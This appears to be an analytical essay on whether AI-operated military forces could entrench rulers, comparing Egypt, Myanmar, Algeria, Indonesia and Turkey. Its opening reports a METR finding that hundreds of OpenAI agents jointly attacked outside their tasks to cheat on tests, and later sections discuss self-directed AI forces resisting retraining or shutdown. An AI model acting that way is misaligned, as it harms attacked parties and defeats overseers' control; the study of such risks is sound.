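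METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used a shared message board joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined, most of them quickly.

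No human had ordered the attack, and the agents had no commander, though a few did much of the coordinating. In their recorded reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they expected it to help the group find ways to cheat on the tests, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk.

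This is evidence against assuming that AI systems will obey reliably, since the company running the agents did not keep them within their instructions. It also suggests that a large group can form very quickly if its members share a goal. Officers in Geddes's game follow a coup because they fear ending up on the losing side, but these agents already had a common aim, so a first mover did not need to frighten them into joining.

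But the incident doesn't show that AI agents generally form a bloc. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them. Most of the others probably never found it, so their absence doesn't mean they refused to join. Those that did find it usually had impossible tasks, which gave them a shared reason to cheat. Coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and METR did not see the agents reach their main goal, which was to find a general way to fool the test's scoring.

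The agents also worked together for only a few days, inside computer networks, and had no weapons or territory. METR did not investigate whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. So the incident does not show that AI systems in an armed force would turn on their commander or stay united for years.

### What could still stop the ruler?

Developers could train military AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as Forethought recommends. This would help against a general who openly ignored the law, but Myanmar's generals presented their coup as lawful. A system would have needed accurate information that the elected president had not resigned in order to refuse. Forethought also asks what a system should do when authorities disagree about the law. If the army controlled the system's information and training, a rule to obey the law might give civilians little protection.

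Rulers would probably find it harder to eliminate rivalry over who can command the force. Suppose three generals control an AI force together. If each can give orders alone, whoever acts first can arrest the other two. If any two can give orders, each pair has a reason to exclude the third before he sides with one of them against the other. If all three must agree, nobody can use the force against the others, but any of them can block its use during an uprising. Forethought recommends that several officials approve orders, which makes sense for protecting a democracy. In a junta, the same arrangement would recreate the quarrels that tend to bring military regimes down.

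Identical systems could also fail together. Suppose an army has 100 battalions, each with a 1% chance of refusing to fight in a crisis. If they decide independently, the chance that ten or more refuse is less than one in ten million. If all 100 run on the same software that has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing the whole force is 1%. Human battalions influence one another, so an army's real risk is higher than in this example. Still, Myanmar's army survived thousands of separate defections, while a single fault that an enemy could exploit in every machine might disable an entire AI force. A ruler could reduce this risk by buying from several developers, but the resulting forces might fight one another.

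Until robots can repair themselves and their bases, human technicians could refuse to work. There would be far fewer of them than there are soldiers now, so the ruler could pay each one more and watch them more closely. If 5,000 technicians replaced 134,000 soldiers, the same wage bill would pay each almost 27 times as much. But each would be harder to replace, and threats work less well on someone who can damage a machine without anyone noticing. The technicians could probably win high pay and some influence. To stop a ruler from repressing the public, they would have to refuse together, which Myanmar's soldiers have not managed to do.

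### What each kind of force would still need

By definition, a human-commanded AI force reliably obeys its commanders, so the table assumes that someone has solved the problem of loyalty. METR's findings are a reason to doubt that a ruler could be sure that the force would obey.

| Internal need | Human-commanded AI force | Self-directed AI force |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience when ordered to repress | Mostly solved. This would be its biggest advantage over a human army. | No human gives the orders, but the systems would still have to act on common decisions. |
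| Pay and privileges | Much reduced. Commanders, technicians and suppliers would still expect rewards. | No pay for the systems, though any people they relied on would need a reason to cooperate. |
| Protection against coups | Still needed, mainly against people with command access, the software's supplier and hackers. | Still needed against people who try to retrain the systems or switch them off, and against systems with different aims. |
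| Agreement on succession | Needed as much as before. | No ageing leader to replace, but new versions would have to share the old ones' aims. |
| Unity | Easier while there is one chain of command, but at risk if the commanders quarrel. | Plausible for a short joint effort, unproven over years. |

An AI force might make succession harder for its human commanders. A ruler who names an heir gives that person a reason to take over early, while a ruler who names nobody leaves his followers to fight over his place. In a human army, the heir also needs the support of other officers, and winning it takes time and gives the ruler some warning. In an AI force, the heir might need only the ruler's command access. If the ruler shared it early, the heir could remove him at once, but if he never shared it, he could die without leaving anyone able to command the force.

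Min Aung Hlaing took a milder form of this risk when he gave the army to Ye Win Oo. He still has ties to other generals, who might hesitate to act against him. With an AI force, he would not have that protection once he had handed over control.

A self-directed force would face a similar choice whenever it could replace its software with a more capable version. The old systems would lose control to a new version with different aims, but if they refused to upgrade, they might fall behind a rival force. They would have an advantage over a human ruler if they could examine a successor's aims or copy their own into it, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

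## What did these armies need from civilians, and could AI supply it?

A force that never disobeyed would still have to collect taxes, run ministries and deal with foreign governments. According to Geddes and colleagues, the sociologist Morris Janowitz argued in the 1970s that military rulers need civilian supporters to survive but would probably fail to win them. Samuel Finer, another scholar of the time, emphasised how much soldiers depend on the existing bureaucracy. In 1985 Christopher Clapham and George Philip wrote that a military regime is stable only if it can find civilian allies who accept a subordinate role in return for a share in running the state and in its benefits.

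Officers proved better at finding allies than Janowitz expected, but they do seem to need them. Jaafar Nimeiri, the colonel who took power in Sudan in 1969, first made policy with the Communist Party. Ben Hammou recounts that after quarrelling with the Communists, Nimeiri founded his own party rather than try to govern with soldiers alone.

The armies of Egypt, Myanmar and Algeria obtained five things from civilians: administration, information about opponents, organised support, acceptance at home and abroad, and income.

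### Running the ministries

Within days of Myanmar's coup in February 2021, doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff began refusing to work for the junta, in what they called the Civil Disobedience Movement. Many public hospitals and bank branches closed, which showed the army how much it depended on civil servants. The junta dismissed or arrested strikers and ran many services badly, but it stayed in power, so an army can evidently survive poor administration for years.

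A strike like this would do less harm if AI systems did the office work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect governments to automate because AI systems can process far more information than officials can. AI systems that rulers can control also won't take bribes or build up followings of their own.

Myanmar has automated little so far. The government is building a central biometric database and has made its ten-digit identity number compulsory for many everyday activities, according to Biometric Update's *Myanmar's digital ID strategy comes amid a fraught landscape*. Its pilot of electronic identity cards covers 110,000 people, or about one in every 500. The cards have to work offline because of the war. Software can check an identity in seconds, but only after registration teams have travelled to schools and remote villages to enrol people.

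AI could take over a lot of clerical work well before it could replace the people who inspect a well, vaccinate a child or register a farmer. For an army that mainly wants to stay in power, the clerical work may matter more, because it includes tax records, payrolls and conscription lists.

### Finding opponents

Security services have traditionally relied on civilians to tell them who their opponents are. *From creaking Cairo, Egypt plans high-tech leap with new capital*, a 2021 Reuters report, describes doormen in the older parts of Cairo as a network of lookouts. Egypt planned to install at least 6,000 cameras to watch every street in its new desert capital. Context's *CCTV cameras will watch over Egyptians in new high-tech capital* quotes a critic who calls the project a surveillance city.

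There is no conclusive public evidence that Egypt has used facial recognition directly for political repression, according to 3arabawy, the newsletter of the Egyptian journalist Hossam el-Hamalawy. The admission is somewhat more credible because he is a critic of the government. Such evidence would be hard to obtain, though, because Egypt's data protection law exempts some security agencies. The new capital may protect the rulers mainly through its distance from Cairo's crowds. When Sisi opened the army's headquarters there, he linked it to preventing another uprising like the one in 2011, according to New Lines Magazine's *Egypt’s Counterrevolution Erects a Monument to Its Own Survival*.

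The evidence from Myanmar is stronger. In March 2024 the army introduced the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS), which combines identity records with facial recognition. Officials use it at checkpoints and hotels. Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar* reports the army's claim that the system led to the arrest of 1,657 fugitives between 7 March and 21 May 2025, about 22 a day. Some of them may have been ordinary criminals. EU SEE's *Myanmar Intensifies Digital Repression Infrastructure* reports that in September 2025 police and soldiers checked hotel guest lists near the temples of Bagan and arrested nurses and teachers who had come on pilgrimage. They belonged to the Civil Disobedience Movement, a strike that had begun more than four years earlier.

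In the past, the army would have needed someone in Bagan who recognised the nurses. A protest leader quoted in Burma News International's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents* says that junior officers don't know who is who, but an identity number can now make them suspicious. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) similarly argues that AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of watching a whole population. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) adds that rulers may need fewer public displays of force if citizens know that the police can identify them later.

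Myanmar's army still uses many people to watch civilians. ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026) describes overnight checks of guest registers and pro-military networks that monitor critics on social media. It cites military data showing more than 20,000 detentions for online content between 2024 and May 2026. *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase* (Wai Phyo Mint and Bamrungchok, 2026) cites an independent count of 30,426 political arrests over five years, only hundreds of them solely for online expression. The independent count may have missed many short detentions, or the army may have exaggerated its figure to frighten people.

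People also have to sort out false matches. Suppose cameras check a million people a day, of whom 100 are wanted, and the software recognises 90 of them but wrongly matches one in 1,000 innocent people. The software would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only 8% of the people it flagged would be wanted. An army could arrest them all, but it would fill its prisons with people who had done nothing and give their families a reason to oppose it.

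Surveillance is also weakest where Myanmar's army has the most to fear. More than 130 of the country's 330 townships have had long internet blackouts, according to Wai Phyo Mint and Bamrungchok. A blackout makes it harder for rebels to communicate, but it leaves the army with fewer messages to intercept. Facial recognition is of little use against an armed group that openly holds a town.

An army can know who its opponents are without knowing how many people would oppose it if they could. Myanmar's generals badly overestimated their party's support in 1990 and 2015. Better surveillance could make this mistake more likely, because people who think the army is reading their messages will hide their opinions.

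Automation still leaves political power with whoever controls the information. Ye Win Oo ran military intelligence for five years before he became commander-in-chief. In *Myanmar's intelligence chiefs*, Selth (2026) sees his rise as part of a resurgence of the intelligence service. Foreign suppliers matter too. Biometric Update's *Myanmar elections draw attention to its digital surveillance record* lists the Chinese companies Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua among the makers of the country's surveillance equipment.

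### Changing minds

AI systems can already out-argue trained people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

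The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

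AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, which would suit a government willing to lie.

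But most of the effect wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. A government would probably have to keep talking to people, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

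Armies also need people to act, for example by voting, campaigning or running a local office. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested action more directly with 14,779 British adults. Conversations with AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. The strategies that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. Filling the conversation with facts was effective at changing opinions, but it gained the fewest signatures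 of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

An army could therefore use AI to mobilise its sympathisers. Myanmar's army had some, since its party won 28% of the vote in 2015. But the participants in both sets of experiments were paid volunteers, and they were asked for only small commitments. A Burmese voter who hates the army may never start a conversation with its AI, and signing a petition takes far less effort than running a party branch for ten years.

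### What a party promises its members

A ruling party gives ambitious people a stake in the regime's survival, which propaganda does not. Svolik has argued elsewhere that such parties demand work from junior members first and reward them later, so members who have already done the work want the regime to last.

Suppose a young organiser who joins a party gives up income worth 1 a year for ten years, then has an even chance of a senior post worth 5 a year for another ten. Joining costs him 10, and his expected reward is 25 if the party survives and keeps its word, so he should join only if he thinks the chance of that is above 40%. A clever message might persuade him that the chance is higher than it is, but he can also see what happened to the people who joined before him.

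Parties also supply large numbers of people. Egypt's loyal party ran short of municipal candidates. An AI system could have written the candidates' speeches, but people would still have had to stand for election.

The more capable an AI force became, the harder it would be for its rulers to make believable promises to such people. Party leaders have reason to keep their word because they will need new recruits and because members who feel cheated can work for a rival. Both reasons weaken if AI can do the members' work. Forethought warns that a ruler could eventually replace even his closest allies with AI systems. An ambitious person who expected this would want payment in advance, and once he had the money he would have little reason to care whether the regime survived.

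The posts might also disappear. Governments use jobs in ministries and state companies to reward supporters as well as to get work done. If AI runs the tax office, the ruler has fewer jobs there to offer. He could keep people on with nothing to do, but they would know how easily he could dismiss them.

A human commander could make his promises more believable by giving his allies some control over the force, but that would bring back the rivals he had hoped to be rid of.

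A self-directed force might find some promises easier to keep. It would not grow old, and if it controlled great wealth, a few thousand comfortable posts would cost it almost nothing. But low cost would be a weak guarantee, because people could not check the systems' goals or whether the next version would keep the last one's promises.

### Who would be president?

Formal civilian rule is useful because it gives foreign governments and lenders a president and a parliament to deal with, whatever they think of how these people came to office. India and China received Min Aung Hlaing after he became president, according to Outlook India's *Myanmar's Military Intensifies Civilian Attacks Under New Leadership* (2026), although human rights groups and some Western governments had called the election a sham. Egypt also keeps holding elections, but critics said the 2025 parliamentary vote lacked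 real competition, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Egypt* (2026).

An AI system cannot become president, as a retired general can, or own shares in companies, as officers can. Egypt's constitution, for example, requires a president to be at least 40 and to have Egyptian parents. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it.

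Company law may leave more room. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a company could be set up to follow a program's decisions and then keep existing after its last human member left. Other lawyers dispute this, and no court is known to have tested it. An army that can write a constitution could also use it to let AI systems own property or hold office, though foreign banks and courts would not have to recognise the arrangement.

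None of this would be much of a problem for an AI force with a human commander. The commander could become president himself, as Min Aung Hlaing did, or choose a civilian for the post.

A self-directed force would need people to hold office, sign contracts and own its companies. These people could limit the force by refusing to sign, warning others or asking foreign governments for help. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that even the harshest authoritarian state cannot frighten an AI system into obeying the law. Foreign governments would have the same problem, but they could still threaten the people the force depends on, for example by freezing the president's bank account.

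Algeria's experience suggests that a front man's power depends on the army's support. Bouteflika could break up the intelligence service while he had a friendly army chief, but he lost the presidency, despite his titles, once the army chief turned against him. A civilian president of a self-directed force would probably be just as weak while its AI systems agreed with one another. He would have more influence if they disagreed, or if people who could still switch them off supported him.

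Dependence on civilians therefore seems more likely to hide a united force's power than to limit it. Algerians cannot tell whether their president or their army chief picks the head of internal security. If an AI system drafted the list of candidates and wrote the briefing on each, even the president might not know how much of the decision was his. Other governments might not want to find out if they could do business with him.

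### When rulers no longer need people's work

The armies also depend on civilians for money. Egypt's army relies on lenders, tenants and contractors, and Myanmar's relies on its companies' customers. All three rely on taxes or on the oil that workers extract. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this dependence is a large part of why governments serve people at all.

One argument is that states have depended on citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers, and have had to provide things such as schools, political rights or the rule of law in return. If AI did most of the work, it would also generate most tax revenue. A government would then lose little by neglecting its citizens, who would no longer have the power to bargain with it. Nobody would have to plan this, because competition between companies and between states would push each of them to automate.

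A rough calculation shows how the bargaining would change. Suppose people produce 60 of a country's output of 100, about the share of American output that goes to workers, and the ruler takes a fifth in tax. A year-long general strike would cost him 12 in tax. Suppose also that he values staying in power at 200 and that unrest has a 5% chance of bringing him down, an average loss of another 10. The next table compares the most he should concede to avoid both the strike and the unrest in three kinds of state. All the numbers except the 60% are invented.

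| | Cost of a strike | Expected cost of unrest | Most he should concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that lives on people's work | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Oil-funded state (people produce 10) | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| State with an AI workforce and AI force (people produce 10, unrest succeeds 0.5% of the time) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Kulveit and colleagues compare the AI-funded state with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxpayers. The comparison probably understates the danger, because an AI-operated force could also replace police officers and soldiers, which oil money can't do. Algeria's rulers still needed both, so they had a strong reason to raise pay and subsidies when uprisings spread through the region in 2011.

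Researchers disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general effect, while Michael Ross finds one mainly since about 1980. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison with oil is therefore more worrying for countries like Egypt, Myanmar and Algeria, where citizens have little power to lose, than for established democracies.

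Algeria's oil is in its own territory, but the most capable AI models and the chips that run them come from a few foreign companies. AI currently costs these armies money. If an army someday relied on AI instead of taxes for revenue, much of the profit might go abroad. The army would also depend on suppliers who could cut it off, which Egyptian taxpayers cannot easily do.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict. These accounts describe changes that reinforce one another but hardly any that would slow the process, as if societies would not organise to prevent disaster. People might even revolt before AI makes them powerless, because they expect it to. *Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that AI will leave authoritarian states with growing numbers of unemployed and disaffected citizens.

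This is a fair criticism of any forecast of a smooth decline, but it is less reassuring in these three countries. Egyptians in 2011, Algerians in 2019 and Burmese after 2021 organised on a huge scale, and the armies remained dominant even where they gave up a president. Early resistance would also have to come while the army still needed human soldiers, technicians and taxpayers, and people may not recognise that moment.

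### How far AI could meet each need

These verdicts assume AI systems considerably more capable than those of late 2026, but not robots that can do every physical job.

| Need from civilians | Human-commanded AI force | Self-directed AI force |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Mostly met for office work. Field work would still need people. | Much the same, but human officials would have to put their names to decisions. |
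| Information about opponents | Mostly met for identifying people, much less for judging how many oppose the ruler. | The same. It would also have to watch anyone able to switch it off or retrain it. |
| Organised support | Poorly met. AI can mobilise sympathisers, but allies would fear replacement. | Poorly met. People could not check whether it meant to keep its promises. |
| Acceptance at home and abroad | AI adds little, but the commander can take office himself. | Not met without human office-holders and owners. |
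| Income | Possible if AI does much of the country's work and the ruler controls the proceeds. | Possible on the same condition, with people or companies holding the money in law. |

Of the things these armies needed from civilians, organised support is the one AI could least supply to a human-commanded force, but such a force might need less of it. Military rulers built parties partly as a counterweight to their fellow officers, and a single commander whose force reliably obeyed him would have no officers to counter. He would want a party mainly to win elections, and he might stop holding them. If several commanders shared control, each could still use a civilian following against the others.

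## Are the three countries a better guide to AI forces than the juntas that withdrew?

A past case is a good guide to a new one if whatever caused its outcome is also present in the new case. Myanmar's army looks more like an AI-operated force than Algeria's does because it uses drones in its daily fighting, but that similarity doesn't make it a better guide. The army had dominated the country for about 60 years before it flew many drones, so they can't explain why its dominance lasted.

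How useful a case is depends on the question. Algeria shows how an army can hide its power behind a president, but it is little help in judging whether AI systems would quarrel with one another. The most informative comparisons are with the armies of Indonesia and Turkey, which had similar advantages to the three that lasted and used many of the same techniques, but still lost power. Brazil and Argentina are less informative because they had ordinary juntas.

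### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil's officers took power in 1964 and left in stages. From 1974 President Ernesto Geisel, a general, gradually relaxed censorship and repression, and in 1979 his successor signed an amnesty that covered both exiles and torturers. In 1984 huge crowds demanded a direct presidential election, but Congress rejected it, and an electoral college chose the next president in January 1985. Part of the generals' party deserted to the opposition candidate, Tancredo Neves, who won by 480 votes to 180. Neves fell ill before he could take office, and the presidency went to his running mate, José Sarney, who had led the generals' party until 1984.

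Argentina's officers, who had ruled since 1976, had much less time to prepare. They invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, surrendered to Britain in June, and held an election in October 1983. They had strong reasons to stay in power. Geddes and colleagues note that Argentina's regime, unusually, had spread repression across many units and officers, so many of them could expect a trial. The generals granted themselves an amnesty, but the new Congress annulled it, and in 1985 a court convicted five former members of the juntas. Trials resumed in the 2000s after a long interruption, and courts have since convicted more than a thousand people.

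Geddes discusses a common explanation for the difference, which is that armies with a better record in government can bargain for a continuing role and protection from trial, while armies that leave in disgrace cannot. She finds this plausible but warns that such concessions may matter only briefly. Brazil's amnesty proved fairly durable, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2010.

Brazil's exit was also the more typical one. Croissant reports that 29 of the world's 71 transitions to democracy between 1974 and 2010 began under military rule, and that the armed forces influenced the transition in 26 of them. Only a few armies, such as Argentina's and Greece's, had to give up power because of a military disaster. None of the 29 transitions happened because rebels defeated a military government.

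### Indonesia: a strong party and a divided army

Indonesia's army used nearly all of the three countries' techniques, which makes it a harder case for anyone who thinks those techniques keep an army in power. General Suharto took over from President Sukarno after the army crushed the Communist Party in 1965 and 1966. Under a doctrine called *dwifungsi* ("dual function"), the army had a political role as well as a military one. Officers held reserved seats in parliament, served as ministers and governors, ran businesses and dominated the ruling party, Golkar. The army also had territorial commands across the country, which helped Suharto put pressure on rural voters.

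Golkar won about 74% of the vote in May 1997. Then the Asian financial crisis struck, and the economy shrank by about 13% in 1998. That May, students occupied the parliament building, Golkar's chairman called on Suharto to resign, and 14 ministers refused to join a new cabinet. Senior commanders also deserted him, which Croissant considers crucial. Suharto resigned on 21 May, and his civilian vice-president, B. J. Habibie, took over.

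By then Suharto had been weakening the army for years. From the 1980s, according to Croissant, he concentrated power in his own hands and promoted civilians in Golkar. His use of promotions and patronage had split the officers into winners and losers by the mid-1990s. Dorsey and Cruz-del Rosario also blame his favouritism towards relatives and allies in the armed forces. One of those relatives, his son-in-law Prabowo Subianto, commanded the strategic reserve until Habibie removed him the day after taking office.

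Indonesia's army still had its party, parliamentary seats and businesses in 1998, but its officers no longer had a common interest in defending Suharto. Myanmar's army was more united. Croissant traces this to coups that included every branch of the armed forces, so that no faction could undermine the government from within. He adds that Myanmar's officers never regarded politics as separate from soldiering. Indonesia's officers did, so they could give up politics and remain soldiers.

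Indonesia's officers withdrew from politics fairly willingly. After a speech by Habibie in favour of reform, the armed forces commander, Wiranto, said the military was prepared to share political power, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Officers left most civilian posts, and the army cut its ties with Golkar. The military's last appointed members left parliament in 2004 after nearly 50 years of reserved seats, according to Harsono's *Military Marching Out of Parliament* (2004). But an East-West Center study eight years after Suharto's fall found that the army had kept its territorial commands, the main source of its political influence and unofficial income.

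Under Prabowo, Indonesia's elected president since October 2024, the army is returning to civilian work. A 2025 law opened more civilian posts to serving officers and raised their retirement age, according to The Jakarta Post's *Remilitarization and the fight for civil supremacy* (2026). In June 2026 parliament passed a similar law for the police, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesia Parliament amends law to allow police to serve in civilian government*. Prabowo is also adding military commands, which critics fear will weaken civilian authority in the regions, according to Indra's *Prabowo’s expansion of military commands fuels militarization concerns* (2026).

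Indonesia's courts can still limit the army. On 15 October 2026 the Constitutional Court gave the government and parliament two years to let civilian courts try soldiers for ordinary crimes, according to Human Rights Watch's *Indonesia* (2026). A 2004 law had provided for this change but depended on a further law that no government passed. The army lost office in 1998 but may not have lost its influence for good.

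An AI force under one ruler would have few officers who had been passed over for promotion, so the split that hurt Suharto most might never develop. But Suharto's party leaders and ministers also deserted him, and that could happen to any ruler who still needed such people.

### Turkey: from the council table to the courtroom

Turkey's army governed openly for less than five years in total. According to the political scientist Tuba Eldem, it ruled directly for nearly a year and a half after the 1960 coup and for three years after the 1980 coup. It also intervened in 1971 and 1997 by issuing demands through the National Security Council, where generals sat with ministers, and both times the elected prime minister resigned. The 1982 constitution required governments to give priority to the council's decisions, according to the American broadcaster PBS (2008).

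The army also used other familiar techniques. Former generals and admirals held the presidency for most of the years between 1960 and 1989, and the officers' pension fund owned stakes in large companies. But when the generals allowed three parties to compete in 1983, the one they favoured, led by a retired general, came last.

Turkey's army lost its formal powers first. Governments hoping to join the European Union passed reforms that made the country's security council an advisory body. Parliament also gave itself control over the army's off-budget funds, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Weakening of Turkey’s Military*.

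The army still had political ambitions after these reforms. In April 2007 the general staff published a statement on its website opposing the presidential candidate of the governing Justice and Development Party (AKP). Earlier governments had given way to such warnings, but the AKP called an early election, won 47% of the vote and made its candidate president.

Kuru (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Military Tutelage in Turkey*, argues that the warning failed because the army's political power depended on civilian allies in the courts, parties and media, who grew weaker after 2007 and were replaced by a rival elite. Those allies had supported the army because they feared Islamists, Kurdish separatists and communists, in his account. Cook's emphasis on the European Union better explains the earlier reforms, so the two accounts cover different stages of the army's decline. It lost its legal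 powers first, and later lost the allies who had helped it manage without those powers.

Prosecutors then charged hundreds of officers with plotting coups, in the cases known as Ergenekon and Sledgehammer. *Civil-Military Relations during the AK Party Era* treats these trials and the reforms as the main reasons the army's political role shrank. Courts later overturned the convictions, partly because evidence had proved to be forged, but the officers had already lost their careers. In 2010 voters repealed a clause, similar to one in Myanmar's constitution, that protected the leaders of the 1980 coup from prosecution. In 2014 a court sentenced the coup's leader, Kenan Evren, to life in prison.

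In July 2016 part of the Turkish army attempted a coup. Most units stayed out or resisted, crowds blocked the tanks, and the attempt failed overnight. The government then dismissed thousands of officers. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has since concentrated power in his own hands, so ending the army's dominance did not secure democracy.

Turkey's experience suggests that a force which governs through civilians can lose power when its civilian allies do. That would be a serious weakness for a self-directed AI force that needed people to hold office for it. But such a force might not accept defeat the way Turkey's generals did in 2007. The generals still had the troops for a coup but may have doubted that the public, or their own officers, would support one.

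### Would the reasons for leaving affect an AI force?

The table lists the main reasons armies withdraw. The verdicts on AI forces draw on the earlier comparison of what armies need from soldiers and civilians.

| Reason for withdrawal | How the three armies blunted it | Human-commanded AI force | Self-directed AI force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits in the force | Bargaining among senior officers, and purges of rivals | Acts on the commanders, hardly on the machines | Acts only if the systems' aims differ |
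| Professional norms | They made guarding the state part of a soldier's job | Acts on commanders and technicians | Absent, unless developers built in a lasting equivalent |
| Economic failure | Oil, foreign loans or their own companies | Acts through the cost of chips, power and spare parts | The same, with no soldiers to pay |
| Mass protest | Egypt and Algeria dropped a president; Myanmar's army fired | Weak while the force obeys and its technicians keep working | Weak, unless people can still switch it off |
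| Defeat | Egypt blamed one commander in 1967; Myanmar found conscripts and Chinese help | Acts strongly, since one fault could disable every machine | Acts strongly, for the same reason |
| A safe exit | They obtained immunity and good careers without leaving | Weak, because a commander who hands over the force keeps no protection | Weak, because people would probably retrain or delete the systems |

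The most important difference may be whether rulers can leave office safely. When Brazil's generals stepped down, they still had an army whose officers knew and trusted one another. A new government that wanted to put the generals on trial had to consider what those officers might do. An AI force would obey whoever received command of it. The departing rulers could keep some protection by keeping command, but then they would not really have withdrawn.

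Geddes's game of army factions shows how much this could matter. With the original payoffs, a minority faction that expects a payoff of 4 in the barracks prefers to leave power once its chance of losing an open split exceeds one in fifteen. If commanders of an AI force expected only 0 after leaving, because they would have no army behind them, that threshold would rise to one in three. If they expected −5, because prison was likely, it would rise to two in three.

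These payoffs are only illustrative, but on this reasoning a group that commanded an AI force would tolerate much more dangerous quarrels before giving up power. Its members would be no better at settling those quarrels, so its rule might last longer and end violently, whereas many juntas withdrew early and often peacefully.

### The case for using the three countries

An argument for using Egypt, Myanmar and Algeria as the guide might run like this:

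1. Juntas withdraw because of pressures such as splits, protest and the appeal of a safe return to the barracks.
2. The armies of Egypt, Myanmar and Algeria stayed because they weakened those pressures.
3. An AI force would feel most of those pressures only weakly.
4. It would therefore probably stay in power, as those armies have.

There is fairly good evidence that these pressures drive juntas out. Economic trouble and protest often make quarrels among officers worse, so the pressures are hard to separate, but the argument doesn't depend on separating them.

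The claim about why the three armies stayed is much weaker. They were chosen because they lasted, and they stayed dominant even when particular techniques failed. Indonesia's and Turkey's armies used similar techniques and lost power. A defender could reply that what counts is whether the pressures were really weak, and that in Indonesia they were not, because favouritism had divided the army. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test. If we wait to see whether an army survived before judging whether it had weakened the pressures, the claim will always appear true.

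Whether the pressures would have only a weak effect on an AI force depends on how reliably its machines obey. If they obey, mutiny and desertion largely disappear, but commanders can still quarrel, the force still depends on suppliers, and a foreign army can still defeat it.

The conclusion that an AI force could stay in power also depends less on the three countries than it seems to. If such a force did not face the pressures that drive juntas out, it would probably last even if Egypt's army had lost power in 1960. The juntas that withdrew would then be the more useful evidence, because their exits show which pressures end military rule. The three countries would mainly show what long army rule looks like, with its front men, land deals and managed elections.

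### The case against using them

The main objection is that the three armies survived through human ties and incentives that AI systems lack. Egypt's officers can expect well-paid second careers, which an AI system doesn't need. Senior officers in all three armies have spent decades in the same institution, which helps them judge whom to trust when a president falls. The armies also claim credit for national independence.

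This objection is weaker than it looks when applied to patronage. Egypt's generals need lucrative posts to give officers partly because discontented officers could overthrow them. A force that could not become discontented would not need such posts. The rulers would need them only for other people they still depended on, such as technicians, suppliers and civilian allies.

Shared careers are harder to dismiss. If humans commanded the force, they would still need to trust one another, and they might have fewer ways to build that trust if machines replaced the officer corps in which they had made their careers together. AI systems might have a substitute, because copies of one model share their training. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated quickly, but only for a few days, whereas Egypt's officers have settled their disputes for decades.

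The objection is strongest on prestige, because prestige influences the public, and a force of obedient machines would still need it. A human-commanded force could keep the old army's name, flag and anniversaries, and might inherit some of its popularity. A self-directed force could do so only while people believed that officers still commanded it.

However, Brazil's and Argentina's officers also had careers, classmates and national symbols. If such ties make human armies a poor guide to AI forces, the objection applies to the juntas that withdrew as well as the armies that stayed.

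### A strongman, a junta or neither?

A force that obeys one person resembles strongman rule more than it resembles a lasting army or a junta. Strongmen seldom negotiate their way out of power, because they often face prison, exile or death after losing it. Geddes and colleagues also report the political scientist Jessica Weeks's finding that military strongmen start more wars than juntas or civilian dictators do.

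Some of this probably applies to AI forces too. The commander of an AI force would have similar reasons to fear losing power, and he could start a war without risking many of his own soldiers' lives. Defeat in war might then become one of the more likely ways for him to lose power.

But strongmen also fall to coups and uprisings, and an obedient force would make both harder. Strongmen seldom leave by choice, and their record is therefore a better guide to how a ruler with such a force would leave than to how long he would last. If he died without a clear heir, his rule might end as suddenly as that of many personal dictators.

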